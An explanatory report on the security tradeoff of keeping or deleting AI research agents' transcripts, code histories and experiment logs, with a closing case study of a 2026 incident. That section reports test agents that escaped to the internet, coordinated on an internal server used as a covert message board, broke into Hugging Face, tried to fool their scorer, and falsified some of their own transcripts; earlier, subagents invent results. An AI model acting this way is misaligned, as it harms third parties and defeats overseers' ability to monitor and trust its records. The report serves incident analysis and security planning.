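# Keeping or deleting the logs of AI research agents: the security tradeoff

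## What AI research agents record

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and runs research tasks by writing code, launching experiments and using tools over many steps. Companies that build large AI models now use these agents in their own research, for instance to speed up training code or to test an idea on a small model before paying to train a large one. While an agent works, the software around it saves nearly everything it receives and produces, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the code and the results.

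These records help a laboratory debug its agents, reproduce results, investigate misconduct and train later models. They also put its research secrets in a form that a thief can copy, and each extra month of storage or extra copy gives the thief more to take.

This report covers the records AI developers make of their own research, not the chat logs of ordinary users, which raise different problems, mostly about privacy.

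### One task, from instruction to report

Suppose a researcher at an AI company asks an agent, in three sentences, to test whether a new learning-rate schedule would improve a small language model. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns, and a schedule varies that rate over the run. The steps in this example are ordinary.

The record begins with her instruction. The platform adds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the agent may use and often some internal notes on how the company's training code works.

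The model then writes out a plan and starts on it. Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, for "reason and act", in which they alternate between written reasoning and actions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says the record of each step contains the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and the observation returned by the environment.

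The observations take up much of the record. When the agent opens the training script, the tool call returns the text of the file, and that text is recorded. Passages from internal documents are recorded the same way. After a dozen such steps, the record holds pieces of the company's code and internal notes that the agent never changed and the researcher never mentioned.

Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, also records the agent's edits. It saves each committed version with a time, an author, a short message and a link to the previous version. If the agent tries one approach on a branch (a separate line of versions) and then gives up on it, the branch stays in the repository until someone deletes it. Even then, Git by default keeps the commits recoverable for some weeks.

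To train its test models, the agent submits a job to the company's computing cluster with a file that sets the model size, mixture of training data, learning rate, random seed and number of chips. The job records its loss, a measure of prediction error, every few steps. The first job runs out of memory and leaves an error trace. The agent reads the trace, writes down a guess at the cause, changes a setting and submits the job again. Suppose it goes through this loop eleven times, and two of the variants beat the old schedule.

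At the end, the agent writes a half-page report with a chart, which the researcher reads in five minutes. The material behind that report can be very long. Huo and colleagues say that agent runs to fix a problem in a software project often take more than 40 steps, and that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel.

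### Three kinds of record

| Record | What it is | What the example leaves in it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The ordered record of one agent run: instructions, the model's written reasoning, tool calls and their results | The request, the guesses at what went wrong, the text of the files the agent opened, the final report |
| Code history | Every saved version of the code an agent wrote, including abandoned branches | The code for the nine schedules that lost as well as the two that won |
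| Experiment log | The settings, measurements and outputs of a training or test run | Eleven settings files, the loss curves, the error trace |

Some papers, Huo and colleagues' among them, say "trajectory" for transcript.

The transcript, code history and experiment log overlap. An edit to a file is also a tool call, so the new code appears in the transcript as well as in the code history. Whenever the agent checks on a job, loss figures from the experiment log appear in the transcript too. A laboratory that deleted only its code histories would therefore still have much of the code in its transcripts. The code history preserves less of what is in the transcript. It shows what changed, with perhaps a line on why, but any record of how the agent arrived at the change is in the transcript.

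The platform captures tool calls and their results automatically, while the agent writes its own account of its work in the commit messages and the final report. Cranefield and Oren (2026) observe in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that an agent that may have to answer for its conduct may also need to decide what information to preserve. On a platform that logs everything, the agent can make that choice only for the notes and summaries it writes.

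Experiment logs often point to checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Checkpoints are far larger than text logs, and the theft of weights is a separate subject.

### Where copies collect

The first copy of the transcript is on the orchestration platform, the software that starts agents, gives them tasks and passes their tool calls to the machines that carry them out. Something has to store the transcript at least until the run ends, because a language model keeps no memory between calls and must be given the earlier text each time.

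The machine the agent works on accumulates a second set of records as a by-product. Its local caches hold a working copy of the repository, downloaded data, the command history and temporary files, all of which remain until someone wipes the machine.

Monitoring creates another place where transcripts may be kept. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company oversees its agents. According to the summary in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, every action passes through an online monitor before it takes effect, and a separate offline monitor analyses the activity afterwards. The offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week go to human reviewers. Offline monitoring needs transcripts that outlive the run, and a flagged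 transcript may well sit in a review queue as well as on the platform.

Some copies may leave the company if it uses a hosted service to inspect its agents' transcripts, because the vendor then stores them on its own servers. Huo and colleagues name LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize AI and Maxim AI as platforms that show developers traces of an agent's run, including its decisions and tool calls. They also describe OpenTelemetry, a set of shared conventions that makes it easier to move such traces between tools. Langfuse is open source, and a laboratory can run it on its own servers. That these products exist does not prove that any leading AI developer sends its research transcripts to one.

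Backups copy all of these records on a schedule and tend to outlast the originals. Deleting a transcript does not remove it from earlier backups.

The number of people who can read these logs is also growing. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Each new reader needs an account, which gives attackers another way in even if the reader doesn't get a copy of the logs.

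### What a person would leave unwritten

If the researcher had tested the schedules herself, she would probably have committed the version that worked and posted a chart in the team's chat. People would remember only vaguely that someone had tried the nine that failed, and her reason for trying the third idea before the second would be lost.

An agent writes such things out because it has little choice. Over a long task, the model can use later only what is in the text it receives, so the hunch, the doubt and the reason for dropping an idea all become text. (Whether the written reasons are the real cause of what the agent did is a separate problem, and a serious one for anybody who wants to use a transcript as evidence.)

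*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, and counts human expertise among the places where these insights reside. As agents take over more of a laboratory's work, more of that expertise ends up in files. Human researchers also leave chat messages and design documents, so the difference is one of degree. An agent's transcript still leaves out whatever the person who set the task knew but did not type, such as why the question was worth asking.

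### How much text

Anthropic has published the most useful figures on scale, all of them self-reported. According to Soni's Reuters report on the September post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic's model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. On the scale this term comes from, created by the AI-tracking nonprofit Epoch AI, "leads" means that a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task. Anthropic reports no area of the measured work in which Claude is fully autonomous. It also acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads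 26% of its AI R&D work*.

None of these numbers gives the volume of text, but a rough estimate is possible. It takes three assumptions:

- 30,000 agents run around the clock (Anthropic's figure for August, held constant).
- Each produces 1 million tokens of transcript a day (a guess).
- Each token takes 4 bytes (a rule of thumb for plain English text).

Multiplying the three figures gives 120 GB a day, or about 44 TB a year. This counts a single uncompressed copy and no checkpoints, and a year's worth would fit on a handful of hard drives.

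The guess of a million tokens per agent per day is the weakest part of the estimate, but it can be checked against the number of decisions. A billion decisions in a 31-day month, spread over 30,000 agents, is a little under 1,100 per agent per day, so a million tokens a day would mean about 930 tokens per decision. That is plausible for some brief reasoning plus a tool's output, but it may be low. A run of 40 steps that filled 100,000 tokens would average 2,500 tokens a step, which would raise the total to about 320 GB a day.

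How the platform saves the text matters more. If it stores the full input of every model call, it stores the early steps again with each later one. For a run of 40 steps of equal length, this multiplies the text by about twenty and increases the 44 TB to roughly 900 TB, which is still a small amount of data for a company that trains frontier models.

The number of transcripts is less certain. Business Today reports that the offline monitor flags one to two transcripts in every thousand, and Mint reports 100,000 flagged a week, which together imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. But if the monitor covered only the agents behind the billion decisions, each transcript would contain two to five decisions, far fewer than a 40-step research task. Either the monitor covers much more than that platform, or many of the transcripts it counts are fragments of runs. The figure can be used to indicate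 volume but not to count research tasks.

On any of these estimates the text is cheap to store, so storage costs give a laboratory little reason to delete it. The risk of exposing the text may be a greater concern. Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, give some idea of how a developer regards evidence about its own research. METR had access to internal data for about eleven weeks, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that sharing what drives the speedup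 "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". The redactions covered evidence about the pace of research in general, and METR does not say how much of it came from agents' transcripts.

### Terms for keeping and deleting

The *retention period* is how long a laboratory keeps a record before deleting it. The *detection lag* is the time between an event and when someone starts to investigate it. If a laboratory deletes transcripts after 30 days and first suspects a problem 60 days after the event, the investigators have no transcript to read. A *legal hold* is a duty to stop deleting records because of a lawsuit or an investigation, whatever the retention period.

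Besides simply keeping or deleting logs, a laboratory can use several techniques to limit what a thief can reach. An *ephemeral workspace* is a computing environment that the platform creates for one task and destroys, along with its local caches, when the task ends. *Encryption at rest* means storing data in a form that nobody can read without a key. *Cryptographic erasure* means destroying every copy of that key, which makes the encrypted data unreadable everywhere it is stored, including in old backups.

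A *compartment* is a set of records that only a named group of people and systems may read. A *tiered archive* moves records to storage with fewer readers and slower access as the records age. A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a record, and an altered record produces a different digest. A laboratory that has kept the digest can check that a transcript is the original, but it cannot rebuild a lost transcript from the digest.

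## Records for debugging, reproducing results and training later models

A laboratory that deletes its agents' records saves little on storage and can no longer do work that depends on them. Engineers use the records to find out why a run went wrong, researchers need them to repeat a result, and teams building the next model can use them as training examples. Each use requires different records, kept for different lengths of time.

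### Finding the first wrong step

In the learning-rate example, suppose the company tries the agent's winning schedule on a larger model and it does worse than the old schedule. An engineer has to find out why.

She works backward from the agent's report. The numbers in its chart match the experiment log, so the agent did not make them up. She then compares the settings files and finds that the winning jobs used half the batch size (the number of examples the model processes per training step) of the run with the old schedule. In the code history, she finds the edit that halved it, with the message "fix memory error". The transcript shows that the first job ran out of memory and the agent halved the batch size to make it fit. For the old schedule, the agent copied the score from a run that a colleague had made a month earlier at the full batch size. This made the comparison unfair, and all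 the careful work that followed depended on it.

Researchers call this search *failure attribution* and its target the *decisive step*. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the fault, but an agent usually continues after a mistake. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50.

Researchers disagree about which step counts as decisive. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step that introduces a significant error nobody repairs before the end. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a second agent was supposed to check the work and missed the error, the paper assigns the blame to that agent. In the schedule example, the first definition picks the copied score, and the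 second would pick the reviewing agent if there was one. An engineer who wants to fix the system needs to know about both, so she needs the transcripts of every agent involved.

### How often models find it

Reading 150 steps for every failed run is tedious, so the obvious remedy is to have a model do it. Who&When, the first benchmark for this, came out in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, averaging 22 steps, in which people marked the decisive step. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that traces the dependencies between steps backwards from the failure. It identifies the exact step in 46.0% of the runs from automatically generated agent systems and 29.1% of those from hand-built ones.

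The decisive step is much harder to find in longer runs. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs from coding, travel-planning, web and other tasks. The runs average 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive one. When every method used the same DeepSeek model, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and the method from *FALAT* found it in 2.8%. The same five scored between 30% and 36% on Who&When. Zhang and colleagues' own method found the exact step in 24.1% of their runs and came within five steps of it in 37.4%. It summarises the run in segments, rereads the original text of the suspicious steps, and compares that text with the instructions the agent had received.

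In some of those misses, the model may have picked a step that a sensible person would also pick. When two of the project's 22 student annotators marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher score. Its method found the exact step in 90.86% of 6,257 failed runs in which the benchmark's makers had planted the errors. On 218 failures that arose naturally, it found the step in 27.06%, and this figure is the better guide to a laboratory's real failures. The planted runs were also shorter, at about 6 recorded steps each against 27, and the method had far more of them to learn from, so the gap has several causes.

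How the model reads the run also matters. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compares AgentScope, a structured method, with a single model that reads the whole run and gives a verdict. AgentScope found the right step in 28% to 31% of cases, and the single model in 2% to 4%. Both used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which are well behind today's models.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested 13 current models with a method that avoids the argument over labels. They gave each model the complete record of a failed run and asked it to choose one step and a replacement action. Their software restored the run to the moment before that step, inserted the new action, and let the original agent continue from there five times. As a control, it also restored the same moment with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. Over 62 failures, the best model, xAI's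 Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring model by 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model fixed.

That help is useful, but the tasks came from a simulated retailer's back office, where a program can check every refund to the cent, and the run was already known to have failed. In research, a failure often goes unnoticed until much later. For now, a model can give the engineer a shortlist of steps, but she still has to open the original transcript to see which one is right.

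### What the log has to contain

A laboratory worried about theft might log only times, tool names and error codes, and leave out the text. Zhu and Pu (2026) measured the drawbacks of doing this in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They built 312 artificial agent runs, 216 with a planted fault, and showed five models the same runs with different parts of the log removed.

With only the metadata, which included tool names and arguments, the models could tell faulty runs from clean ones almost perfectly, but they correctly identified the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. With the full log, they identified it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Removing only the fields that recorded the agent's choices reduced every model's accuracy at identifying the step to zero.

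The zero result is partly due to the design, because Zhu and Pu planted the faults in pairs that look identical once those fields are removed. But the pattern also held when they checked 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. The models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of these runs with the content and in none without it.

The text that an agent receives matters as well as what it writes. Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failures in full, including the prompts, the messages between agents and the system's configuration. Their best method that worked from the record alone found the decisive step in 30.3% of runs when given the full record, and in 17% when given only the agents' outputs. In a research transcript, the inputs contain the company's code and internal documents, so a security team would most like to delete them, but debuggers need them.

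Huo and colleagues advise organisations that deploy agents to keep transcripts for at least as long as the rollout lasts, indexed by task, date and outcome. In research, the nearest equivalent is the time until someone has tested the result in a larger experiment, which is when the fault in the schedule example was discovered. That could be weeks or months, which directly affects how long to keep the logs.

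### Why a second run is a poor substitute

If a question comes up after a transcript has been deleted, giving the agent the same task again may not reproduce the original run. A language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so two runs from the same instruction can differ from the first sentence and end up testing different ideas.

Canale and Soulis found that rerunning an agent may not reproduce its failure. They kept only failures on tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely got right when restarted from an early point in the run. Yet when they restarted those runs from a random step with the agent's own action unchanged, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Failures are less likely to recur with better agents. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, in 210 attempts on 70 tasks, only three recurred often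 enough to count as systematic, and on replay the agent succeeded in those 60% to 80% of the time.

Many failures recur on a rerun, especially with weaker agents. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset on which plain reruns fixed only 6.90% of failures. But the second failure may have a different cause from the first, and nobody can compare the two without the original transcript.

The model may also have changed, since a provider can update it without changing its name. Zhu and Pu had to drop one model from their study because the model identity returned with its answers varied between requests. A laboratory that runs its own models can avoid this problem by keeping the exact weights and agent software, but it then has to protect those weights, which a thief may want more than the transcript.

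Agents also depend on things outside the model, such as web pages, packages and services that other teams run. A year later, a page may have changed and a service may no longer respond, but the original transcript still records what the agent saw at the time.

Careful replay avoids some of this difficulty, but it depends on the records. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis's software repeats every recorded action and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. That works in a simulated office but would be very expensive for a research run in which each action may be a training job. When Chen and colleagues gave their method a working copy of the system to experiment on, in addition to the full record, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain from having the inputs in the record was several times larger.

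### The small set that repeats a result

Repeating an experiment takes much less than explaining it. Somebody who wants to get the same numbers from the same code needs six things.

| Item | What it is | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The identifier of the exact commit that ran | A later edit changes the result and nobody notices |
| Data fingerprint | A digest of the training and test data | The files have changed under the same name |
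| Settings | Model size, learning rate, batch size and so on | The second team guesses |
| Random seed | The number that starts the program's random choices, such as the order of the data | A lucky run looks like an improvement |
| Software image | A frozen copy of the operating system and libraries | An update changes the numbers or breaks the code |
| Model version | The exact model that the experiment started from or called | The same name now leads to a different model |

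Apart from the software image, these items are a few lines of text, and several only point to something stored elsewhere. A fingerprint can confirm that a dataset is the right one but cannot recreate it, so the laboratory has to keep the data and the code as well. Even with all six, the second run may differ slightly from the first, because chips that work in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. If the effect under study is small, it is better to run the experiment with several seeds than with one.

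None of this involves running the agent again. The winning schedule is code that anyone can run, so randomness is much less of a problem here than in a rerun of the agent. The six items don't show why the agent tried this schedule, or what it had tried and dropped before.

### A worked case

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models take on. The other asked how TabPFN, a model for tabular data, could detect that its data had shifted. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source agent software OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs (the chips used to train AI models). Researchers who had written the original papers then graded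 the agent's papers on a scale of 1 to 6, giving the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1.

The agents did well on repeatability, supplying the code behind every result and a single script that reproduces them all, although the repository had a sprawling set of folders. Anyone could rerun the TabPFN paper and get its numbers, but that wouldn't strengthen its argument. The paper concludes that nothing inside the model helps to detect the shift, and the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the jump from a few failed tests to that conclusion "a huge leap".

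Nguyen could see the problem from the paper alone. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out how the agents had produced it. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. Subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task) invented or misreported a result five times. The main agent caught it each time, so these episodes don't appear in the finished papers.

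The logs also let the team test another explanation for the failures, a bug in the agent software that kept forcing restarts. The agent lost some of its working context at each restart, which happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the personas run. The two runs still failed in much the same way, so Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug was the cause. Two runs are weak evidence, but without the logs the team could not have compared the number of restarts.

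The coauthors disagree about what the failures mean. Some see a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or an early fixation on one idea. If the logs are kept, someone else can revisit the question, whereas a summary written by one side would already reflect that side's conclusion.

Both kinds of record caused a security problem, even in this academic setting. One agent committed an access token, which works like a password, to the repository. Deleting the token from the current files would leave it in the older versions that Git keeps, so somebody has to check even the material for a simple rerun before sharing it. One of the two papers was still unpublished, so the team withheld the detailed logs of that run and the agent's paper because they would have revealed the unannounced research.

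A laboratory should keep the six items for as long as anyone builds on the result, which may be years. They carry some risk, since the settings of a working method may be just what a competitor wants, but they are small and easy to guard. The transcript's explanation of the choices matters most while people are still deciding whether to believe the result. After that, a page on what the agent tried and why it stopped can serve much of the same purpose, provided someone writes it and checks it against the transcript before the transcript is deleted.

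### Training on past runs

Developers can also use records of past work to improve the next agent. The simplest way is to have a model read them and suggest changes to the agent's instructions. Kirgis and colleagues tried this by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs, but it helped little. The model made broad changes based on a single case and did not address the basic problems.

A more thorough method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Usually, an automatic check, such as whether the tests pass or the loss is lower than the baseline, first selects the successful runs. Further filters remove duplicates and runs in which the agent cheated the check. Software then splits each run into examples. In each example, the input is the text the agent had in front of it at a given step, and the target is what it wrote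 next. Tool results stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Training adjusts the weights to make the targets more likely.

The filter is the weak point because it can pass flawed runs. It would have passed the run in the schedule example, where two of the new schedules appeared to beat the old one. A model trained on that run would learn to mistakenly compare results across different batch sizes. Good training data therefore depends on the debugging described above, and on still having the transcript when the engineer finds the fault.

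Failed runs can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores several attempts at a task, then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. But most steps in a long failed run may have been sensible, and making them all less likely teaches the model little. Failure attribution could help by identifying the bad step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing long runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and the resulting labels as often ambiguous, and looks for ways to learn from failures without them.

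Programs trained on labelled failures have been good at diagnosis. Duan and colleagues used the 6,257 planted failures, training their program on four fifths of the runs and testing it on the rest, in rotation. The program compares the marked step with the other steps of the same run and learns which words and fragments of text indicate the error. Averaged over eight kinds of agent system, it found the exact step 88.5% of the time. The best of three general-purpose open models, with no training on these runs, found it 62.3% of the time, so the labelled failures added about 26 points. On the 218 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program scored 27.1%, compared with 18.8% for the better of two rival trained methods.

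Other researchers have trained a language model, AgenTracer, for the same job. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes how they started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. They produced training data by replaying runs and planting faults, so a laboratory can create some of the failures it needs instead of archiving them all. Duan and colleagues' low score on natural failures is a reason not to rely entirely on artificial ones.

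These gains are all in spotting mistakes. None of the studies measures how much better an agent gets at research when its developer trains it on its own past runs, which is the gain a laboratory would want from keeping every transcript for training.

A lighter option is to turn past runs into short written instructions, or "skills", for later agents to read. Huo and colleagues describe systems that do this, including Trace2Skill. Skills can be wrong or contradict each other, and a bad one makes the agent perform worse. But because they are text, a person can read, correct or delete them.

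### Which records keep their value

Most old transcripts will probably not be useful for training later models, because a stronger model will produce better ones.

Canale and Soulis encountered this problem when they tried to renew their collection of failures. A weaker agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had yielded 21 usable failures on the first 20 of their tasks. The stronger Qwen 3.8 Flash succeeded on its first attempt 92% of the time and yielded no usable failures across all 70 tasks. They would have learned little about the stronger agent from a library of the weaker one's mistakes. Training a better model to imitate old successes may likewise pull it back towards an older model's habits. A company that runs agents on Anthropic's scale also has plenty of new transcripts.

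The exceptions are the real failures of a strong agent. They get rarer as agents improve, and each one takes more attempts to find.

A later model cannot recover a measured outcome by reasoning alone. Near the end of the personas run, the agent committed its remaining resources to a new method and tested it for nine hours on three GPUs. The method failed decisively. That result takes up a few lines, but without them even a much more capable model could only guess at it or spend the 27 GPU-hours again. The same holds for a frontier laboratory's larger experiments, which use vastly more compute.

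Measurements lose value when the company changes its architecture or its data. They also mislead if they get separated from the settings of the experiment. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial data. If the archive recorded only "did not work", a later agent would skip an idea that nobody had tested fairly.

For training later models, most transcripts are probably useful for about one model generation, but the logs of expensive experiments are worth keeping for years.

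### Content that stays in the weights

A laboratory that trains a model on its transcripts and then deletes them keeps the benefit of the training but does not remove all of the risk. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write what was in the transcripts, and some of their content stays in the weights even if the laboratory deletes every backup. The model may repeat a passage, or use an unpublished technique when a task calls for it.

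It is hard to say how much of a given transcript survives in this form. Models tend to retain text they have seen many times better than text they have seen once, so a technique that appears in thousands of transcripts is more likely to be retained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind it. The sure way to remove the content is to go back to a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and train again without those transcripts. A laboratory that deletes the transcripts without retraining can no longer use them for debugging, but some of the security risk remains.

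The RAND report sets out five security levels for algorithmic insights, matched to five levels of attacker, and counts the first two as basic hygiene. At level 2, a developer should not use highly sensitive insights indiscriminately to train models whose outputs outsiders can see. Someone has to review any such use for risk, the resulting model has to stay within the same security boundary as the insights, and its outputs must not make a leak beyond that boundary meaningfully more likely.

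This control is awkward for a company whose research agents run on the model it sells. If the company trains that model on its agents' transcripts, customers can query a model that has learned from its unpublished research. To follow the control, the company would have to leave out the sensitive transcripts or train a separate model for internal use. Even with a separate model, sensitive content can reach the public one if the internal model later writes training examples for it.

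The control mentions documentation, design notes and evaluation data, and a research transcript can contain all of these. The company therefore has to sort its transcripts before the training run, because it can't remove them from the model afterwards. It would also help to keep a list of which transcripts went into which model. Without one, nobody will know, once the transcripts are gone, which weights to guard as closely as the research itself.

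## Records as evidence of what agents did

Someone investigating misconduct can't assume that the transcript is accurate, as an engineer debugging a failed run usually can, because the agent may have altered it. The important events may also have happened weeks before anyone looked, and people outside the company will want to check the company's account.

An incident in July 2026 tested records in all of these ways. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their work, a hacking test, differed from the learning-rate example, but they ran on OpenAI's research infrastructure and left the same kind of transcripts. Several groups have since reconstructed what the agents did, each from different records.

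### From the first signs to detection

OpenAI's technical report on the incident begins on May 8, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on the internet, which it had no way to reach. The agent attacked the package service, an internal server that agents download software from, to try to get a connection. The attack failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another there, and on May 26 agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

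On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. They were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

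The agents' traffic brought the service down late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet by July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's next alert, on July 19, concerned activity inside its own network, which nobody had yet connected with the Hugging Face intrusion.

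OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face by comparing the two companies' records. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service.

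Longer retention would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI had records of the message board in June, and its responders had looked at them. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The records became useful after the break-in, once investigators knew what to look for.

### What the victim could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

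Many of the details came from a third party's sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The third party, a customer of a cloud provider, had left it open, and the agents had taken it over as their base. While shutting down the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs. The count of 17,600 actions therefore includes only those it could recover, and the true total may be higher.

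Hugging Face used AI models to read the logs, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An AI developer has its own models, but it may need to arrange in advance for investigators to use one without these filters.

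Hugging Face had only the agents' actions to go on, and inferred from them that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Outside investigators who later read the agents' reasoning found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been no use to them.

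This difference affects how a company would prevent a repeat. It could store the solutions somewhere safer if the agents were looking for them, but if they were trying to fool the scorer, it also has to deal with impossible tasks and with agents that would rather cheat than report failure. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acted, and OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. But the question could hardly have come up if OpenAI had kept only a list of commands.

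### Six days with the transcripts

The outside investigators were two members of METR's staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues two main sets of records: a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries amounted to over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. From these, they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

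The first batch was much smaller, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can be misleading because it leaves out agents that read the board and did something else. After the investigators pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board. It gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

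Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their collection of transcripts was by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the run, so the collection contained a bit over 90% of that activity. Some of the missing parts were lost when an agent's workspace reset, and an unknown share of transcripts broke off early.

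The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each run. OpenAI told the investigators that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording a timestamp with each action takes only a few bytes, so a laboratory that leaves it out saves almost no storage.

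A larger problem was the volume of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million (an assumption), the collection held about 3 billion words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute nearly a century of full-time work. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free model access.

The agents used to analyze the records were not reliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The people checking the analysis agents' work caught some errors only after a while and expect that others remain.

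GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of deception in its output but could not rule it out. A laboratory that wants a second opinion needs the original transcripts, whether it has a different developer's model read them now or waits for a better model.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, some of the recorded tool calls were not the ones that had run. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, so they looked for ways to make the record look better. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in doing this.

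The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the output could not have come from the recorded command. They found no transcript in which an agent had hidden a large part of its work. They give 7% as a low estimate because the model that searched for falsifications missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators think extensive falsification is unlikely, though it might leave no trace, because they would then expect to find some cases between the small tests and a perfect forgery.

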